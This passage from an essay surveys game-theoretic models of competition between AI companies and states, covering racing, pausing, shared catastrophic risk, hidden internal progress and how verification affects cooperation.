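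The record so far favours the sceptics, because followers, including China, have kept catching up. But the argument for a single winner concerns what happens once AI can do most research, and past technologies may be a poor guide to that. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) separates temporary gains from leads that reinforce themselves. A companion article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, discusses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match the leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. It points out that a follower can catch up in capability without catching up economically if the leader's early profits have already begun to compound. Nobody has yet shown how large or long-lasting a lead must be to become permanent. A cautious government can reasonably take the possibility seriously but has no good grounds for treating it as certain.

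Even if there is only one winner, how much a competitor loses by not winning depends on who wins. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the winner of a safe race gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W ranges from 0 to 1. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If W is 0.1, the loser gets nine-tenths of the winner's payoff, perhaps because the two want much the same world.

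Suppose a competitor values winning safely at 1, losing to a rival that builds superintelligence safely at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at 0. It can step aside and let the rival build safely, or it can race, which gives it an even chance of winning but creates a probability r of catastrophe. Stepping aside is worth 1 − W, and racing is worth (1 − r)(1 − W/2), so racing is better only if r is less than W/(2 − W). When W is 1, losing is as bad as catastrophe, and racing is better at any risk short of certain catastrophe. When W is 0.5, the limit is 33%, and when W is 0.1, it is about 5%. An engineer at Google who mainly wants AI to cure diseases has a low W and should therefore accept very little extra danger to stop Anthropic from getting there first, while a Google shareholder may have a higher W and accept more.

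The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition over advanced AI, disagree with many of their players about how bad losing would be. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and are strongly committed to Western values, became more willing over the years to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because they considered that far better than a global catastrophe. In the games, however, countries that were behind often started a war near the end to prevent a rival from locking in its power and values, even when safety work had gone well. These are impressions from role-play, but they suggest that the leading competitor's promise to leave others alone will matter only if they believe it.

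### Who wants what, and how anyone could tell

Companies that care about profit probably have a ψ below 1, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Pay or prestige that depends on being ranked first pushes ψ towards 1. Large companies may also value money almost linearly, because twice the profit is worth about twice as much to their shareholders. Managers might then take a gamble with the company that they would not take with their own savings.

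A government's concern for relative gains can vary by issue. Grieco notes that, according to the political scientist Charles Lipson, states care about relative gains only in security matters, while Keohane thinks they care about them only when they want positional goods such as status. On either view, a government could be glad if a rival used AI to cure cancer and alarmed if it used AI to find flaws in submarines. But many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and a frightened government may treat all of them as weapons.

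People who want AI to shape the distant future according to their ideals may have the least interest in sharing. If they think that having twice as much of the universe arranged as they wish is twice as good, each additional share is worth as much to them as the last, however much they already control. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* starts from the view that, without serious coordinated efforts, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, but it rejects the inference that very good futures must therefore be unlikely. Still, anyone who thinks the range is narrow and expects rivals to miss it has a reason to want control.

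Behaviour alone may not reveal these preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, links states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, not to differences in what they want. The post on absolute and relative gains explains this by analogy with firms, which economists assume maximise profit both in competitive markets and as monopolists, although they behave differently in each. Similarly, a government that restricts chip exports might want to be ahead for its own sake, or it might fear what its rival would do with the chips. If reliable defences against AI-driven attacks reduced the danger, a fearful government could relax the restrictions, while one that wanted to be first would keep them.

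Responses to offers can give more precise evidence. Suppose a government accepts a deal worth 10 to itself and 15 to its rival but refuses one worth 10 to itself and 25 to its rival. If it judges by the formula above, its ψ lies between 0.4 and 0.67. A refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because a negotiator may turn down a good deal in the hope of a better one. Offers of a sure share instead of a risky attempt at everything could also help to distinguish logarithmic from linear value.

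Grieco recommends testing a theory where it is least likely to succeed. Grieco suggests that those who think states can cooperate for absolute gains test their view on military dealings between East and West. If the United States and China both kept an agreement on military AI even though one of them gained more, that would be good evidence for this view. The realists' view would pass a similarly hard test if close allies with little fear of one another turned down profitable AI projects because a partner would gain more.

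## The race as a single choice: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or deadlock

Two competitors can end up in a different game if they revise their estimate of the danger, even if their aims stay the same. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Vaughn Papenhausen, a doctoral student in philosophy, works out when this happens. The earlier example, in which winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, comes from the same work.

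### Four quantities

Let W be the value of winning the race with a superintelligent system that stays under control, L the value of losing to a rival whose system stays under control, and D the value of a catastrophe. As before, p is the probability that whoever finishes first loses control, and each side has an even chance of finishing first if both race. If both hold back, each gets 0, so W is positive and D is negative. The last two columns use the values from the earlier example, first with its original p of 5% and then with p at 15%.

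| Outcome | A's payoff | If p = 5% | If p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | (1 − p)W + pD | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only B races | (1 − p)L + pD | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| Both race | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD | −0.45 | −1.35 |

Suppose B holds back. A can get 0 by holding back too, so racing is better only if (1 − p)W + pD is above zero. Writing |D| for the size of the loss, this means:

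p < W/(W + |D|)

If B races, someone will build the system whatever A does, so A's payoff includes pD whether A races or not. Racing is better for A by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive as long as A would rather win than lose. Racing is always the best response to racing, but it is the best response to restraint only when p is below the threshold. With L = −W, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

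The threshold chance of catastrophe is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash, the commentator who wrote that the winner takes all, argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". Papenhausen replies that this is true only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

The threshold does not depend on L, because A cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. So the stag hunt cannot become a prisoner's dilemma, however bad defeat would be.

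Ash also argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those who fear superintelligence think that building it and "firing" it are the same act. A country that kept its promise not to build would have nothing to retaliate with. In the stag hunt above, though, retaliation is unnecessary, because the danger from A's own system is enough to deter A from racing alone. Papenhausen compares this to the fear, during the development of the atomic bomb, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If the chance had been high enough, each country would have had its own reason not to test a bomb, as long as no other country tested one.

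Deadlock appears when losing is less bad than winning is good. Suppose losing to a rival's safe system would leave A no worse off than today, so L = 0. Joint racing is then worth (1 − p)/2 − 9p, which is positive when p is below about 5.3%. The game is a deadlock below that point, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%. Goodwill between rivals can therefore make a treaty less attractive, because each side has less to fear from losing.

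A lead can have a similar effect on one side only. If L = −W but A has a 70% chance of winning when both race, B prefers joint restraint whatever the risk. A prefers joint racing when the risk is below about 4.3%, and would then refuse a treaty that B wanted.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the payoffs of each round form a deadlock. In each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is above about 13%, both players do better if both are always safe, although unsafe play is still tempting in every round.

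### How sure a competitor must be

In a stag hunt, A should hold back only if it is confident enough that B will. Let q be the probability that B holds back. When L = −W, holding back is the better choice if:

q > (1 − p)W/(p|D|)

The numerator of this fraction is the value of winning multiplied by the chance that the winner keeps control, and the denominator is the expected loss from catastrophe. With |D| = 9W, A must be about 90% sure that B will cooperate when p is 11%, 63% sure when p is 15%, and 44% sure when p is 20%. Few governments are ever 90% sure of a rival, so just above the threshold the stag hunt is hardly easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma. Papenhausen notes that once both sides are sure the other will cooperate, a treaty strictly needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

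L matters again because A may be wrong about B. The table shows how confident A must be for different values of L, with W = 1 and D = −9.

| p | Losing is no worse than today (L = 0) | Losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −1) | Losing is as bad as catastrophe (L = −9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 15% | 46% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% | 64% |

Papenhausen is right that the game remains a stag hunt when governments fear defeat. But a government that regards defeat as no better than extinction will hold back only if it has very good evidence that its rival is doing the same. Either side could help by making its own victory less frightening to its rival, for example by credibly guaranteeing the rival's independence.

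### Three other models

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of those who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If so, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the system was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their country's democratic institutions.

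Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Read in the usual order, their payoff table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. Their argument requires swapping these two numbers. With that correction, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This fits their view that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation possible.

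The 11% comes from payoffs chosen for illustration, and their premises point to a higher figure. States that care above all about survival treat domination by a rival as a worst case alongside human extinction, which puts them in the last column of the table above. In another of their examples, the United States believes that a system it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. Holding back would be the better choice only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build, and it is only 80% sure.

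Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

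When its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the gain on the left, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, so a country gains 2 by accelerating. If c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 4, both can stay at the baseline, and each should do so if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. The 50% threshold is the gain divided by c, much like the formula for q above.

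In this model the loser's payoff does affect which game the countries are in. Even if both stay at the baseline, one will eventually develop AGI and the other will come second, so each still has a reason to improve its odds. Papenhausen's competitors, by contrast, can prevent the technology. The fear of losing is therefore a stronger argument against a slowdown, in which someone still wins the race, than against a ban that works. Abraham and colleagues also rule out deadlock by assuming that c is positive and that the two countries have equal chances whenever they choose the same pace. Joint acceleration is then always worse for both than joint restraint.

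*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each can race or pause temporarily to work on safety, and a state that pauses may still win. A winner that paused causes no catastrophe, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing one. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters. A safe win has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C.

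The next table applies the paper's formulas to the case where the loser of a safe race gets nothing and uncertainty about the technology is low. The first column gives the front-runner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, as a measure of its lead. The other columns give the values of C that produce each result.

| Front-runner's chance | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
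|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

When the states are level, whether they race depends on trust over a wide range of costs. A moderate lead narrows that range, and a large one eliminates it. The front-runner can then pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard may race because it has little hope otherwise. Telling the laggard that the front-runner will pause does not help, since the laggard's best response to a pause is to race. The laggard would pause only if it feared catastrophe more or expected to lose less by coming second.

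Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. If the paper's measure of this uncertainty doubles, the limits of 1.6 and 8.9 for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that the size of the catastrophe stops mattering once the race is under way. Tan considers two states that are each about to deploy AGI. Let V be the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of catastrophe (a positive number here), I the cost of deployment and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are:

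First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The payoffs from going first and going second include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is more than I, however large D is. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100, deploying first lowers a state's payoff by 1, and the second state gets none of the prize. Going first is then worth −46 and going second −50, so each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects will leave it far worse off. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

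The same cancellation occurs in Papenhausen's game when B is certain to race, so both models then imply the same choice for A. They differ on whether A should take B's racing as given. Tan argues that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. This is a good reason not to expect fear alone to stop a race. But Tan compares going first with going second, which does not show that two states already racing would refuse to stop together. If stopping is worth 0 to each, both would much prefer it to −46 or −50. The difficulty is arranging for both to stop at the same time, with enough evidence for each that the other has stopped.

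Tan's formula suggests another remedy, which is to share the prize. If second place received half of it, 1 − 2S would be zero and neither state would have a reason to go first. At this stage, a promise to share the benefits may slow the race more than another warning about the danger.

### Whose estimate counts

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and B puts it at 5%, and that both value winning at 1, losing at −1 and catastrophe at −9. B then does better by racing, whatever A does. A would hold back if it trusted B to do the same, but if A knows B's estimate, it knows B will race and so races too. A country that is less worried about catastrophe can therefore force a more worried rival to race.

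Even so, B estimates that it would get −0.45 if both sides race and 0 if both hold back. Both sides could gain from a treaty, but it would need enforcement, because B would break it if it could do so safely.

The sides may also disagree about whose system is more dangerous. Tan shows that if a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, it has an extra reason to go first, worth D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of success. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the state that most fears catastrophe may also be the most eager to deploy.

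The premium matters only if the rival might build. Suppose A estimates the risk at 15% for its own system and 25% for B's, with the other values as before. Racing alone is still worth −0.5 to A, so A would hold back if it were certain that B would too. But to hold back, A now needs to be 71% confident that B will do the same, up from 63%.

Papenhausen points out that most heads of leading Western AI companies take the danger seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Papenhausen concludes that, on their own estimates of the risk, cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms. The conclusion also depends on how much they value winning. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the game is a stag hunt only if catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning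 is good. If the chance is 1%, catastrophe must be more than 99 times as bad.

Some leaders may well value winning too highly for that. A reader of Papenhausen's essay suggested that someone in charge might see rapid progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Papenhausen doubted that government officials think this way but allowed that company heads might. If so, a leader could have a stronger personal reason to race than the public does, even if both agree about the danger.

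Political leaders may also put p close to zero. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Experts also disagree with each other. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Such systems might not cause a catastrophe, so the figure is not an estimate of p.

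*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that the perceived harm from losing control is rising and that a pause may soon be in each state's interest. Much of its evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, and its examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024. Trump made the declaration in September 2026, which suggests that alarm among experts and voters had not yet changed how he described the contest.

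### More danger, more players and more options

In the main calculation, Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligent system can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. In a reply to a reader, Papenhausen considers the case where the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe. In that case, A has a new reason to hold back even when B races, because a second system adds to the danger.

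Suppose the loser also finishes its system and is as likely as the winner to lose control of it. Let k be the probability that the loser's system, once out of control, causes a catastrophe. If L = −W and B is certain to race, A does better by holding back when p is above W/(k|D|). When |D| = 9W, this limit is about 11% if k is 1 and 22% if k is one half. Above the limit, A should hold back whatever B does, so A needs no assurance that B will do the same. If k is only 10%, no level of risk is high enough, and the game stays a stag hunt. The argument therefore depends almost as much on whether the world can contain the loser's system as on how dangerous each system is.

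Restraint gets harder as the number of competitors grows, partly because each one needs assurance about all the others. If A has four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only 66%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts that adding states to its model would leave less room for a pause. Each state also contains players with different interests. The paper notes that a governing party facing an election may prefer policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

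Adding options can change the result in either direction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. When the game is played once, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests a milder option than halting, in which states continue development but pay more attention to safety. This amounts to pacing. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9 again, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the competitor that finishes first was racing and 5% if it was pacing, and that a competitor who paces against a racer has a 25% chance of finishing first. A complete halt is no longer stable, because a competitor that paces while its rival halts gets 0.5 instead of 0. Joint pacing is stable, because each side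 gets −0.45 and would get about −0.73 by switching to racing or −1.4 by halting. Joint racing, at −1.35 each, is also stable, so the competitors still face a stag hunt, now between racing and pacing. Under these assumptions, negotiators who insisted on a complete halt would need strong enforcement to keep it, while neither side would have a reason to leave an agreement to pace as long as it trusted the other to stay.

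## The race as a sequence of choices: speed, shared risk and hidden progress

The games discussed so far give each competitor one choice. In practice, a laboratory that slows down in March can speed up again in June if a rival pulls ahead. Slowing down is therefore less risky than those games suggest, as long as the laboratory notices the rival's lead in time. Several models let competitors react to one another or hide what they are doing, and either change can alter which game they are playing.

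### Enmity and too much information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model from which much of this work starts. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

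A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. With n teams, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, it becomes ε/μ more likely to win. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when:

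s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skipping precautions rarely decides the race when teams differ widely in skill. The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster in four cases.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
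|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams and μ at 2, halving the enmity nearly halves the danger whenever the teams have any information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

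In every row, the risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. If it is ahead by Δ, it sets s at Δ/e, because if it took more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. Teams that learn they are nearly level therefore take almost no precautions.

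This result depends on how the race is decided. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) identifies two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals that learn they are close cut more corners on safety. In Armstrong's race, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, so close rivals have the strongest possible reason to cut corners. If luck also played a part, cutting corners would gain them less, and revealing capabilities could make the race safer.

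A laggard's choices may also depend on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Two firms choosing their speed

The teams in Armstrong's model set their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). As before, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, with α larger than β.

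Safety research and institutions can cope with AI up to a level of capability called the safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. As that distance grows, the hazard may rise but never falls.

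The leader can therefore reduce the danger by slowing down. This is the main difference from Tan's deployment game, where the expected loss is the same whether a state goes first or second. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a warning shot could make pacing possible if it convinced both firms that the hazard was higher.

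If both firms race from the threshold, they move further above it and the hazard may keep rising. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing hazard as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. A firm deciding whether to slow down has to weigh the effective hazard against the profit growth it would give up.

Suppose both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g and stay exactly on the threshold. Each loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but avoids (1 − g)β of harm from its rival's. The net cost is (1 − g)(α − β). If only one firm slows down, it loses the full (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts as much as before. These two costs are the boundaries between three regions:

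| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race, and no equilibrium keeps both pacing permanently |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above (1 − g)α | Both pace, and racing by both is no longer an equilibrium |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, meaning that each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and that neither firm could do better from any position by changing its strategy alone.

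In the lowest region, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so in terms of profit the firms are in a deadlock. The middle region resembles a stag hunt and exists only because the rival's progress does harm. If β were 0, the two boundaries would coincide, and a firm would not need to know what its rival would do.

### The worked example

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and an effective hazard of 0.9. The firms discount future profits at a rate r of 3. The boundaries are ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and ½ × 2 = 1, so the example falls in the middle region. If the firms start level on the threshold, the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is:

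Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4

Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.3448

Now suppose one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If both race forever, the gap never changes and the leader still gets 0.3448. If the leader slows to ½ while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader faces no risk, but its profit does not grow, because its own progress adds 1 to the growth rate and its rival's progress subtracts 1. Profits from this period are worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3, or about 0.1504.

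If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader resumes racing too. From then on it gets 0.3448, which it must discount by e^(−0.6), or 0.5488:

0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396

Slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off. It has given up its whole lead for a short period of safety. If the rival had also slowed down, the last number in the sum would have been 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the total would have been 0.3699. The next table repeats the calculation with an effective hazard from each region.

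| Effective hazard | Leader races | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | Leader slows, rival then paces too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4167 | 0.3791 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.1 | 0.3226 | 0.3274 | 0.3699 |

At 0.4, the leader should race even if its rival would be willing to pace, and at 1.1 it should slow down even if its rival never will. The decision depends on the rival only at 0.9. Slowing down then risks 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025, so it is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 17% chance of pacing after it catches up. One-shot stag hunts often require much more confidence, but here the leader can go back to racing as soon as the rival fails to pace.

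Firms can lose the chance to pace. If level firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and meanwhile their profits stop growing while the danger continues. In this example, pausing is better than racing if both firms are half a unit above the threshold, but at a full unit above, racing is better for them even though the hazard is greater. If both firms wait until the danger is obvious, they may no longer want to pause.

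Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety progress does so partly because it lets a firm that paces grow almost as quickly as one that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α and both firms prefer permanent pacing to racing, they can sustain it by threatening to race forever after any departure.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

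All this assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L, during which a new model is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races for this long builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. The rival then races too but never catches up.

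Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same. Joint pacing is still worth 0.4 to each firm. The value of secretly abandoning it is 0.345 if the lag is close to zero, 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 if it is 1. Pacing is sustainable up to a lag of about 0.61. With a longer lag, both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would do better by secretly racing while the other paces, so secrecy has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

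Fudenberg and Koh chose values that show the regions clearly and did not estimate them from real companies, so 0.61 should not be read as a number of months. If the firms discounted profits at 10% a year, for example, one unit of time would equal 30 years when r is 3.

The lag makes no difference in the lowest region, where pacing is impossible even without a lag. Above (1 − g)α, firms can keep pacing with any lag, because each would rather pace than race even if it knew its rival was racing. But even a short lag also makes joint racing an equilibrium again at every level of risk, at least under the weaker definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this part of the model.

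They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work inside the firm. An evaluator would shorten the lag only if its findings reached the rival quickly and the rival believed them, so a confidential report to the firm's own board would not help.

This advice does not contradict Armstrong's curse of information, because the two models concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are before making their only choice, so a close race encourages them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped cooperating while they can still respond. An evaluator who reported both kinds of information would help firms respond to such a rival, but might also encourage them to cut corners.

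### If stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, differs in two assumptions. Two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from developing more advanced technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race cannot go on forever once the danger is high enough. Suppose both firms reach the point where each would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. If A stops there, B has no reason to continue alone, so B stops too. A can predict this, so it can safely stop first. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it and follow.

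With the same kind of profits as in the later model, the firms stop when the hazard reaches α. This matches the later model's upper boundary, (1 − g)α, if safety makes no progress and g is close to 0. Both firms would have been better off stopping at α − β. For example, if α is 2 and β is 1, they stop at a hazard of 2, although they would jointly prefer to stop at 1.

The later model allows restraint in this middle range because the firms can resume racing. B knows that if it keeps racing while A slows down, A can speed up again. A firm that has stopped for good cannot make that threat. Fudenberg and Koh note that reversible stopping could support earlier restraint but could also prolong a race, since rivals can threaten to resume after everyone has stopped. A permanent ban is therefore not always easier to sustain than a pause, though it sounds like a stronger commitment.

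Slow detection is again dangerous. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the hazard is a constant 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to discover that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

Distrust makes faster news a mixed blessing. Suppose each firm fears that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, and gives it only an 8% chance of being rational. In the same example:

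| Average time to discover that a rival has stopped | Result for rational firms |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Both can stop at once if each expects the other to, but both may also race forever |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first can be worthwhile, and both stopping at once is possible again |

When news travels slowly, a firm loses a lot by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, so a rational firm may prefer to stop on an agreed date and hope the rival does too. When news travels somewhat faster, a firm loses less by waiting, so each waits for the other and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels much faster, because a rational rival will then quickly follow. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it leads every firm to wait for proof that the others have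 stopped.

The 8% is low because, in this example, stopping together is worth 10 times the current rate of profit, while racing forever is worth 1.18 times. If the gap were smaller, stopping would require more trust.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if existing systems stay dangerous after everyone has stopped. A firm then cares about how much hazard further development would add, since it faces the current hazard either way. If the hazard is higher by the same amount at every level of technology, the race lasts longer, because the firms have less of a future to protect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing systems can also remain dangerous during a pause, but only until safety research catches up. How a rising danger affects competitors thus depends on whether they expect a pause to make the world safer.

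### More laboratories

The United States alone has more than two leading AI companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a market in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and disaster becomes more likely if someone builds AGI.

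They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account from their policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This is close to Tan's argument, except that it depends on how crowded the market is.

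Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. With few firms, more resources can make development safer, because each firm can pursue both speed and safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain.

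*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the harm from competition. In its model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the laboratories would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

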